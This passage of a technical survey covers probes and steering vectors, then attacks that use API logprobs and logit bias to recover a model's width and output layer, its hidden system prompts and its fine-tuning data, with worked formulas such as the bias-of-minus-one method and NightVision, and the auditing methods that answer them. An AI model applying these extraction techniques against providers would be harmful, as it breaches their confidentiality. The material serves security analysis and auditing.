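The results on medicine and mathematics show that a probe can work on subjects absent from its training data. The form of the training text matters more than its subject. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones.

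*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) shows that a probe's score can depend heavily on the test set. Its probes detect statements that conflict with a supplied text, and are measured by F1 score, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms (1 is perfect). A probe on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.98 on news summaries but only 0.70 on a synthetic set of contradictions.

A probe can also check text that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues passed each model's answers through the other models and found that the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model's probe checked its own answers. *Grounding Probes* passes the finished response through a separate "observer" model, with up to 14 billion parameters, and applies the probe to the average of the observer's hidden states over the response.

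This considerably weakens the case for exposing a closed model's hidden states to catch errors, because a customer can run the closed model's reply through an open-weight model and probe that model instead. The extra run takes time and money, and detection was harder when the text came from a larger model, perhaps because the smaller model reading it had not learned the facts. Success on another model's text may also mean that the probes partly respond to the kinds of statement that tend to be false, such as an exact date for an obscure event, rather than to an internal sign that the writing model lacks the fact. A provider could find out how much its own hidden states add by probing its strongest model directly and comparing the results with those from an open-weight model reading the same replies. Obeso and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

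### Making a steering vector

Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v gives the direction of the change, and α sets its strength. The simplest way to find v is to take a difference of means. A developer collects texts that have the wanted property and texts that lack it, records their hidden states at one layer, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first.

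Suppose the developer wants more formal replies. Two formal texts have the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), with an average of (4, 2). Two casual texts have (1, 2) and (1, 4), with an average of (1, 3). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). With α = 0.5, adding αv to a new hidden state of (2, 2) gives (3.5, 1.5).

The same vector can detect formality. Its dot products with the formal texts are 8 and 12, and with the casual texts 1 and −1. Steering raises the new hidden state's dot product from 4 to 9, past the midpoint of 5 between the two groups.

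Subtraction removes what the two groups share but keeps every difference between them. If the formal texts are all about law and the casual ones about football, v will push replies towards law as well as formality. The usual remedy is to write the texts in pairs that differ only in the wanted property. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls the reliance on such pairs an inherent limitation of existing methods.

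A probe's weights usually make a poor steering vector. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that contain the same random noise, and the property changes only the first. The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. The right steering direction is (1, 0), because adding (1, −1) would needlessly change the second number.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

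A difference of means requires the developer to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds recurring directions in a model's hidden states without labels. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of non-zero entries, so only a few entries are active for any token.

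Each entry is a feature. If the training has worked well, one might be active on text about baseball and another on legal citations. The decoder stores one vector d for each feature, which can serve as v. The strength can also adjust itself to each token through clamping, which fixes a feature at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps: the server encodes the hidden state, replaces the feature's value, decodes the list, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the edited feature cancels out:

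h′ = h + (new value − old value) × d

Clamping the baseball feature to 5 adds 1 × d at a token where the feature is already at 4, and 5 × d at a token where it is inactive.

The features come without names, so a language model usually labels each one after reading texts that activate the feature. These labels can be shallow or wrong. An autoencoder also might not find a feature for every concept a developer wants.

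### Choosing the layer and the strength

A developer normally has to find both settings by trial and error. This search can be tried on a small scale with the Canberra example, where steering by (1, −1) raises Melbourne relative to Sydney but also raises the end marker.

| Strength α | Hidden state | Probability of Melbourne | Probability of Sydney | Probability of the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
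| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

At a strength of 1, the steering has its intended effect, but the reply is empty 40% of the time. At a strength of 2, Melbourne itself is less likely than it was without steering.

Real models behave in a similar way. In *AxBench*, a large comparison of ways to control models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 steering strengths for each concept. With every method, the model followed its instructions less well as the strength increased. When they steered earlier layers, the concept also became weaker in the replies once the strength passed a certain point. Steering by difference of means worked better at the earlier of the two layers they tested in each model, though both scores were low.

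The main signs of failure are these:

- **Loss of fluency.** The model repeats itself or writes broken sentences. A developer should score this separately, since a broken reply can still mention the concept.
- **Side effects.** A reply about baseball no longer answers the question. One cause is that a vector changes many numbers at once. In one attention output in a middle layer, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* identified four dimensions that helped when changed and two that did harm.
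- **No effect.** Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a constant vector at a single layer to make models obey formatting instructions. On three of the four models, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its level without steering, which was 11% or 12%.

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering did nothing, because strong effects on other prompts raise the average. A useful test therefore reports the share of prompts on which steering worked. It also includes unrelated prompts, whose outputs steering should not change.

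### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench covers 500 concepts for each of two layers in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that expressed it, and the Gemma models wrote 72 ordinary replies. Wu and colleagues then tested how well each method could detect the concept in new text and add it to replies. A language model rated each steered reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

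| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes changes to hidden states) | — | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes small additions to the weights) | — | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one vector to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, the simple vectors did as well as asking a language model, with far less computation. The task may have been easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. For steering, a difference of means scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering methods, which fits the noise example above.

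Jørgensen and Hansen replied that poor labels caused much of the SAEs' low score. AxBench took its concepts from a list of automatic labels, so SAEs lost points for bad labels as well as for bad steering. A customer who searches for a feature by its label would run into the same bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features by matching them with the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The test favours the features, because it includes only concepts that had a well-matched feature.

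Heyman and Vandeputte looked for a reason why prompts work better. They had a model write a reply with an instruction in the prompt, then processed the same reply without the instruction and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The result is the exact change that the instruction made at each token. It was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, which a constant αv cannot imitate. Their method, called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), computes the strength from the hidden state itself:

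h′ = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × v

Its best version does this at every layer and uses gradients to find the values that most closely reproduce the prompt's effect. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also varies the steering strength with the context.

On AxBench's layer 20 tests, PSR scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.120 on the 9-billion one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Prompting therefore no longer beats every steering method on this benchmark. However, PSR's margin on the larger model is only 4%, and on the smaller one the replies became noticeably less relevant to the question. PSR also learned from 72 replies that a stronger model had written for each concept, an advantage the prompt did not have.

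A second test removed that advantage by using the models' own prompted replies as training data. The task was to make three models show traits such as sycophancy. At equal coherence, PSR scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 out of 100, while prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6. A difference of means at one layer scored about 30.

Formatting instructions were harder to replace. PSR at all layers reached 69% accuracy on Phi-3-mini (73% with prompting), 69% on Gemma-2-2B (67%), 61% on Mistral-7B (62%) and 72% on Gemma-2-9B (86%). Some instructions contain a number, such as "include two sections", and a single vector for "sections" cannot express the number. Combining the instruction in the prompt with PSR at one layer gave the best results, with accuracy between 83% and 93% on all four models. Coherence fell by six points on Mistral-7B but hardly at all on Gemma-2-9B.

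### The case for steering, and the objection

The strongest argument for steering is that it changes the model's activations directly. Other text in the context can contradict a prompt, including instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A steering vector is not part of that text, so later words cannot contradict it, although an attacker may still overcome its effect. Steering also takes up no context, has an adjustable strength, and leaves the weights unchanged, so customers with different needs can share one copy of the model. The formatting results suggest that it can help even when the prompt is already good. Researchers can also use steering as a causal test of whether a feature is labelled correctly. If amplifying a supposed baseball feature makes the model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

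The objection to steering is that prompting or training does most jobs better. Anyone can write a prompt in a minute, but the steering methods that perform about as well as prompts need labelled examples and gradients through the whole model. They are in effect a small form of fine-tuning, and an API customer could not use them without the provider's help. The less demanding methods, which need only hidden states, still perform much worse. Jørgensen and Hansen, whose results favour SAEs, describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production. They expect prompts to stay hard to beat because developers train models to follow them.

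For ordinary control of replies, the objection is mostly right. In AxBench, prompting improved more with model size than most steering methods did. All the comparisons above involve models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the gap could be wider on the models that companies sell today. Steering makes more sense as a research tool or as a supplement when a good prompt still fails too often. A provider that wants to sell steering would do better to train the vectors itself, as it already does for fine-tuning, than to give customers hidden states and let them compute the vectors by subtracting averages.

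### NNsight and a shared research server

Researchers who study open-weight models need to read and change values at almost any point in the network. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets them do this without owning the hardware to run the models. The paper reports that interpretability research lagged well behind the available models. Of the surveyed papers published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

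The Python library NNsight records the commands inside a marked block of code as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph is a plan of which values to copy out of the model, what to compute from them and where to write the results back. With one option in the code, the researcher can send the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded for many users. NDIF carries out the plan during the model's normal computation and returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

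In the paper's example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three numbers inside layer 16 to a value of 10. The model's most probable next word becomes "lie". The intervention takes three lines of code.

The graph cannot contain cycles, so an experiment can't read a value from layer 20 and write it back to layer 16 in the same pass. Within that limit, it supports much more than steering, including custom attention, gradients and training loops. NDIF receives the whole graph before the computation starts, while Pie receives each call only when a program makes it. Because the graph is data, researchers can store it and send it to colleagues to repeat the experiment on the same model. The design suits research better than a commercial service, because a customer who can save any value can also copy hidden states in bulk.

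### The rise and closure of Goodfire's Ember

In December 2024, Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, launched Ember, a much narrower interface that the company called the first hosted API of its kind. Ember served Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and customers worked with named SAE features instead of vectors.

Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three ways to find features. A customer could search the labels, compare two sets of conversations, or describe the desired behaviour and let Ember choose the features and strengths. Edits could be conditional. In one example, the model becomes funnier when its pirate features are active, and the server stops the reply if their activation exceeds 0.75. Customers could also list the features active at any token. They saved their edits as a short JSON file and sent it with an otherwise ordinary request in OpenAI's format. Such an interface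 never has to return a hidden state, and the provider can decide which features to offer, as Goodfire did when it removed harmful ones.

Goodfire claimed that turning up a refusal feature whenever a jailbreak pattern appeared made a model much more resistant to jailbreaks, without affecting performance, speed or cost. That may hold for edits that are rarely active, but AxBench found that with every method it tested, models followed instructions less well as the steering strength rose. A more modest example used three features to classify the sentiment of financial text, with 75% accuracy.

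AI Engineer, which runs a conference where Goodfire demonstrated Ember in 2025, describes how the tool helped a presenter examine a Llama model's failure to keep a secret. He gave the model his email address and told it not to reveal it. The model agreed, then revealed the address as soon as he asked. Ember let him select a token in the reply and see which features had contributed to that token. Goodfire deprecated the demonstration interface and the API in February 2026, according to AI Engineer.

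Goodfire now promotes a different platform, Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with access on request. According to a profile by the research firm Verdantix, individual researchers can download it for macOS, and companies can run it on their own infrastructure. Silico is therefore for teams that build or own models, and it doesn't replace the earlier service, which let any customer steer a hosted model.

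Goodfire has explained its new direction but not the closure. In February 2026, its *Our Series B* announced a "model design environment" that would use interpretability to build models in a more principled way. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* describes moving from "guess-and-check to closed loop control" of training. This fits the objection that training is the better place to change behaviour. However, the closure is weak evidence about how well steering works, since cost or low demand may also lead a company to drop a product.

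### Steering inside ordinary servers

The open-source engine llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers, has supported steering since 2024. The operator loads a file of steering vectors when the program starts and sets their strength and the range of layers they apply to. The logits processors in vLLM and SGLang cannot be used for this because they run after the layers have finished.

Batching requests from customers who each have their own steering would not be hard. If 32 requests each have their own vector, the server adds each vector to its own request at the chosen layer, and the GPU can do this as one fixed operation. A vector of 8,192 numbers takes 16 kilobytes. PSR needs more memory because every layer has its own v, w and b. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, the total is about 120,000 numbers, or 240 kilobytes.

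The KV cache is a bigger complication. Steering the prompt's tokens at layer 16 changes their keys and values in all later layers, so the server can't reuse a cache computed without steering. If it steers only the reply, all customers can share the prompt's cache. In their tests on personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte saw no substantial difference between steering the reply alone and steering the question as well. A server could therefore steer only the reply by default and lose little.

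### Names that survive an update

NNsight identifies a location by its path in the model's code, such as `model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj`, followed by the indices of individual neurons. These locations are precise within one model but unreliable when reused in its successor. As with vector prompts, a server could accept an edit written for an old model, apply it to a new model of the same width, and return worse output without an error message.

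Feature numbers are even less stable. A 2026 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which Jørgensen and Hansen cite, is titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. Feature 4,812 can therefore mean something different after the provider retrains the autoencoder, even if the language model stays the same. Labels such as "baseball" carry over more easily, but two features with the same label may have different effects.

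Labelled examples are the best candidates for something permanent. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for a Mistral model on text that a Llama model had written, its AUROC was within 0.02 of a probe trained on Mistral's own text. A provider could therefore define "formal" or "probably invented" by a fixed set of examples, recompute the vector or probe for each new model, and keep the same public name. A stable interface would also need the following:

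1. **An exact version** of the model and of any autoencoder in every saved edit, so that the server can reject an edit made for another version.
2. **A documented location**, including whether the edit comes before or after a layer's own additions and whether it affects the prompt, the reply or both. Relative depth, such as 60% of the way through the layers, is a better starting point for a new model than a layer number, though *A Single Direction of Truth* found that the best layer for detection also shifts with model size.
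3. **A relative scale for strength.** Jørgensen and Hansen tried values from 100 to 575 on Gemma-2-9B, which mean nothing on another model. A provider could express strength as a share of the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. In the formality example, αv has a length of 1.58 and h a length of 2.83, so the strength would be 56%.
4. **Test results for every named concept in each release**, covering detection, steering, fluency and unrelated prompts. If "formal" no longer works in a new model, the server should report it as unavailable instead of silently substituting the nearest feature.

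## What detailed outputs reveal about a model, to attackers and to auditors

A provider can offer probes and steering without returning hidden states, but logprobs reveal some of what those states contain. The model computes logprobs from its last hidden state with one matrix multiplication and a softmax, and an outsider can partly reverse both steps. Someone who collects enough logprobs can therefore learn facts about the model that its provider never published. Competitors can exploit these facts, and customers can use them to check that they are getting the model they pay for.

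### Why logits give away a model's width

A model's width, d, is the number of entries in each hidden state h. Since z = Wh, every list of logits z is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights. However many prompts someone sends, the resulting lists span at most d dimensions, even though each list has an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

The model in the Canberra example has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The first two columns of logits below come from that example's two generation steps, and the third comes from a new prompt.

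| Token | h = (1, 2) | h = (2, −2) | h = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sydney | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| End marker | 0 | 6 | 6 |

An outsider sees the logits but not the hidden states. The second column is not a multiple of the first, so the width is at least 2. The third column is the sum of the first two, so it adds no new dimension. Every further prompt would also produce a mixture of the first two columns, from which the outsider can infer that the width is 2. The outsider can also find the width from logprobs. The softmax subtracts the same number from every entry in a column, and the outsider can cancel this by subtracting the column's average.

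In real models, rounding errors keep the lists from being exact mixtures of each other. Attackers therefore compute singular values, which measure how far the lists extend in each independent direction, and estimate the model's width from where these values suddenly drop. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that this estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide but appeared to be 757 wide because its hidden states barely use the other 11 directions.

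The same calculation recovers W, up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. For example, if a provider doubled every hidden state and halved every entry of W, the logits would not change, so no one could tell the two versions apart by querying the model.

### Recovering probabilities that the API hides

An attacker who wants full lists of logits has to work around the top-k limit. In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned five logprobs per position and accepted a logit bias. The attacker could add a large bias B to four hidden tokens, which lifted them into the list alongside the most probable token. Subtracting B from the difference between a hidden token's logprob and the top token's logprob gives the true difference between their logits. With a bias of 10, Melbourne's logit rises from 1 to 11 and exceeds Canberra's by 8, so subtracting 10 gives the true difference of −2. At four tokens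 per query, a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt.

Carlini and colleagues showed that a much stricter API would still leak. Suppose it returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias except −1. The attacker can find the probability p of any other token t in two queries:

1. Without a bias, the top token's logprob is y = z_top − ln N, where N is the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. Token t contributes pN to that sum.
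2. A bias of −1 on t multiplies its contribution by 1/e. The sum becomes N − pN + pN/e = N × (1 + (1/e − 1)p).
3. The top token's own logit has not changed, so its new logprob is y′ = z_top − ln N − ln(1 + (1/e − 1)p).
4. Subtracting gives y − y′ = ln(1 + (1/e − 1)p), and therefore

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) ÷ (1/e − 1)

For p = 0.2, the sum shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.632 × 0.2 = 0.8736. If the top token's initial probability was 0.5, its logprob rises from −0.693 to −0.558. Putting the difference of −0.135 into the formula gives (0.8736 − 1) ÷ (−0.632) = 0.2, the original value of p.

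The method is less precise for rare tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a million shifts the top logprob by only 0.0000006. Carlini and colleagues recovered about 6 bits of each logit this way, compared with 23 bits from a list of five logprobs. Removing logprobs altogether does not stop the attack either, because an attacker who can still set biases can increase a token's bias until the model starts to choose it, and the bias needed reveals the logit. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit.

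### What the attacks of 2024 recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
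| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the logprobs also revealed which of two common normalisation methods the models used. The researchers saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer, because the earlier layers are not linear.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 full distributions from gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $1,000, and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted reply would add a false dimension. Open models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, but the guess is weak evidence about the model's size because a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some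 of its parameters for each token, could have many more in total.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Other providers also removed or restricted logit bias. These attacks mostly no longer work, but they help explain why several rows of the earlier provider table have so few entries.

### NightVision, and the price of 200 billion tokens

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an attacker can still learn without logit bias or a list of candidate tokens. The paper's attack, NightVision, needs only the logprob of the token the model samples and the response time.

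To find the model's width, NightVision needs the logprobs of the same few thousand tokens under thousands of prompts. It uses 20,000 prompts of five random characters, such as Braille signs and emoji. These make the next token so hard to predict that the model spreads its probability widely, and a temperature of 2 flattens the distribution further. The attacker samples each prompt up to a million times, then discards prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared under every remaining prompt. The spectrum of the resulting matrix has no sharp drop, so NightVision estimates the width from where the spectrum's curve bends.

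To estimate depth, it sends long prompts that request very short replies. Response time for these prompts grows roughly in proportion to depth × width × (prompt length)². It finds the constant of proportionality from models of known size, then solves for depth using the estimated width. A formula for a typical Llama-style model converts width and depth into a parameter count. For a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000, the formula gives 8.0 billion parameters.

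Ellis and colleagues tested the width estimate on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. The average error was 23%, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models. Four estimates were exact, but the worst were off by 49% to 64%. For models above 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average, even when the attacker knew the correct width.

The paper puts the required budget at more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters. The largest test used about 800 billion tokens over 20 billion calls, each with about 39 input tokens and one output token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4.1's price as $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those rates, 200 billion tokens would cost $645,000, and 800 billion would cost $2.6 million. For a model priced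 at a tenth of these rates, the 200-billion-token attack would cost $64,500. An API that returned many samples per request and charged for the prompt only once would make the attack much cheaper, because output accounts for only $60,000 of the $645,000 at GPT-4.1's rates.

At 10,000 requests a minute, five billion calls would also take 347 days, and the provider could retire the model before they finish.

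The threat to today's strongest closed models is small. GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models return no logprobs, so an attacker cannot estimate their width. The timing measurements would still work in principle, at a cost of about $30 for 10 million tokens, but without the width they give only the product of width and depth. Ellis and colleagues also tested timing on servers they ran themselves, not on a commercial service that spreads varying traffic over many machines. If OpenAI masks the logprob of any sampled token outside the top 20, as a forum contributor claimed, NightVision would fail on OpenAI's other models too, because it depends on rare tokens.

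Even a successful attack would reveal only a model's approximate size and would not give a rival a working copy. Hiding logprobs does not keep that size secret, because it can also be estimated from the model's replies alone. Ellis and colleagues cite a method from 2026 that does this by testing how many obscure facts the model has memorised.

### Hidden prompts

A system prompt may contain a company's instructions or private data. Every token the model writes depends on this prompt, so the token probabilities contain some information about its wording.

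In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from these traces. The distributions span only d dimensions, so about d logprobs determine a real model's full distribution. In the four-token example, the logits of Sydney and Melbourne determine the other two (Canberra's is their sum). Compressing the distributions this way let the researchers use up to 64 generation steps, while the earlier logprob method used only one.

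| Prompts hidden from Llama 2 Chat | Text alone | Earlier logprob method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in the training data | 21% | 23% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 8% | 60% |
| Conversations about helpful and harmful requests | 1% | 7% | 13% |

The figures are the shares of prompts that each method recovered word for word. Access to logprobs clearly improved recovery a lot over text alone in this test. Recovery rates were lower for the newer Llama 3 Instruct, at 33%, 22% and 5% on the same three sets, although the researchers used fewer generation steps for it.

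The attack also needs far more access than most APIs give. The attacker has to know the logprobs of the same d or so tokens at every step, which a list of the top 20 does not provide. For gpt-3.5-turbo that means about 4,600 logprobs per step, or 147,000 for 32 steps. Training the second model on two million prompts with 16 steps each would take about 150 billion logprobs. Collecting that many is easy with an open-weight model on one's own hardware but hardly possible through a commercial API. Nazir and colleagues propose a way to transfer a trained attack to a new model without retraining, which would remove the need to collect this training data again. The greatest risk is therefore to companies that put a secret system prompt on an open-weight model and let customers read its full probabilities.

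### Fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune a model on expert-written pairs of instructions and responses. In *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who knows all or part of one half of a pair and wants the other half. With a medical model, the attacker might write a plausible list of symptoms and try to extract the diagnosis a specialist wrote for them.

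Asking a fine-tuned model directly for its private training data often fails, because one wrong token early in the reply leads to more errors later. Li, Wu and colleagues use the logprobs of the generated tokens to find places where the reply could have branched, then compare how the fine-tuned model and a base model would continue each branch. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives similar probabilities to "rest" and "biopsy". If "rest" is also likely under the base model but "biopsy" is much less likely, "rest" may reflect general medical writing, while "biopsy" probably comes from the private data. The attacker does not need the exact base model, though having it helps.

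This method reconstructed the data about 10% better than direct questioning on average, and models trained on the extracted data performed about 9% better. These gains are modest, and direct questioning needs no logprobs, so most of the leak comes through the text itself. The researchers' defence blocked their attack while changing the fine-tuned model's performance by less than 3%. A company with valuable training data would do better to adopt such a defence than to rely on hiding logprobs.

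### Distillation

Distillation copies a model's behaviour instead of its parameters, so it is a much greater commercial threat than a leak of the width. Logprobs can make distillation more efficient. A single text reply shows only that the teacher model produced "Canberra" once. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.644, one list of logprobs supplies that exact number, while estimating it from text with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 92 sampled replies to the same prompt.

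The advantage is smaller over a whole reply. Most tokens are easy to predict, and a list of 20 candidates adds little when the first has a probability of 0.999. A student with a different tokenizer can learn from the teacher's text but cannot directly use the probabilities, because they refer to the teacher's tokens. For tasks that require long reasoning, a student probably learns more from the written steps than from the probabilities of the words in them.

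Anthropic's experience suggests that text alone is useful to distillers. The company has reportedly never offered logprobs, yet it said in 2026 that distillers were using thousands of fake accounts to copy Claude.

Finlayson and colleagues consider distillation and prompt recovery known threats that cheaper access to logprobs only makes more efficient. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether their attack is more dangerous than distillation. Withholding logprobs therefore raises the cost of distillation by an uncertain amount, but cannot prevent it if the provider sells the model's text output.

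### Catching a substituted model

Customers cannot see which model a host is running. A host might advertise an open-weight model at full precision but serve a quantized version, which stores each parameter in fewer bits and costs less to run.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether an auditor could detect this. Methods that use only text did badly:

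- Classifiers trained on 10,000 replies from each version told quantized models from the originals about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The same type of classifier is about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart.
- Asking a model who it is revealed its family and developer at most, and a system prompt could make it claim to be another model.
- Benchmark scores hardly differed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when quantized.
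- A statistical comparison of replies to 25 prompts worked for some larger models, but it did no better than chance when the host sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized version.

Cai and colleagues describe comparing logprobs as the strongest software method for detecting a changed model, since even a small change to the parameters alters them. But the same model also gives slightly different logprobs on different hardware and software. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which rules out closed models and is expensive for large open ones. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU can hold.

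The method of Finlayson and colleagues can identify a model more precisely. In the four-token example, the end marker's logprob is twice Melbourne's minus Sydney's for every prompt. A new system prompt changes the logprobs but not this relation, while a model with a different W would almost certainly not satisfy it. In a test on the small open model Pythia-70m, an output matched the checkpoint that produced it and none of the neighbouring ones. The auditor needs full distributions for this check, so the restrictions on logit bias have disabled it along with the attacks.

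### Catching a silent update

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare its current outputs with earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logprobs of the most likely candidates. The logprobs vary between identical requests, so the researchers average each token's logprob over several requests before and after a given time. They then measure the average difference between the two periods and apply a permutation test, which shuffles all the requests into two random groups many times. If few of the random groupings produce a difference as large as the one between the two periods, the model has probably changed.

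They tested the method on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and 58 altered versions of each. The table compares it with two methods that use text. AUROC measures how well each method separates altered models from unaltered ones.

| Method | One round of queries | AUROC | Yearly cost of hourly queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | One letter, one output token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
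| Multiple-choice test | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of replies | 25 prompts, 50 output tokens each | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking's lead over the multiple-choice test could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is not. Logprob tracking was also much more sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the removal of 1 in 1,024 of a model's parameters, while the multiple-choice test was reliable only when 1 in 16 were removed, and the comparison of replies only when half were. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect with every method, because it changes the parameters much less.

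Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models. They flagged none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and two others declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

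An alarm does not show what changed, and new hardware could trigger one. It also cannot reveal that a provider served the wrong model from the start. These limits matter less to a developer with a calibrated threshold, because the developer needs to recheck it after any change.

This check requires logprobs, which only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached on OpenRouter returned. Providers can also obstruct it. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which would raise the check's yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.72. A dishonest provider could recognise the monitoring prompt and send it to the original model, but auditors could vary the prompt.

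Trusted hardware would give stronger evidence than any statistical test. Some recent processors and GPUs can run a model in a sealed environment and produce cryptographic proof of which software and parameters they loaded. When Cai and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model with 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 3% and the first token arrived 16% later. The method needs no logprobs, but the provider has to install the hardware and customers have to trust its manufacturer.

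### What the defences cost honest users

| Defence | Effect on attackers | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen token's logprob | Small: NightVision and the attack with a bias of −1 need no more | Entropy estimates and comparisons between labels |
| No logprobs | Blocks NightVision's width estimate | Every probability-based confidence score, and logprob tracking |
| No logit bias | Blocks the attacks of 2024 | Simple bans on single tokens |
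| Logit bias or logprobs, but not both | Makes those attacks about ten times as expensive | Confidence scores for choices restricted by a bias |
| Random noise | Depends on its size | Accuracy near a threshold |
| Limits on repeated prompts | Slows NightVision greatly | Very little |

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would preserve the feature's most common use. This is safe only if the ban does not affect the logprobs the API returns. If the server removes a token with probability p and renormalises, the top token's logprob rises by −ln(1 − p), and the attacker can solve for p as before. For p = 0.2, the rise is 0.223. A grammar that excludes a single token would leak p in the same way.

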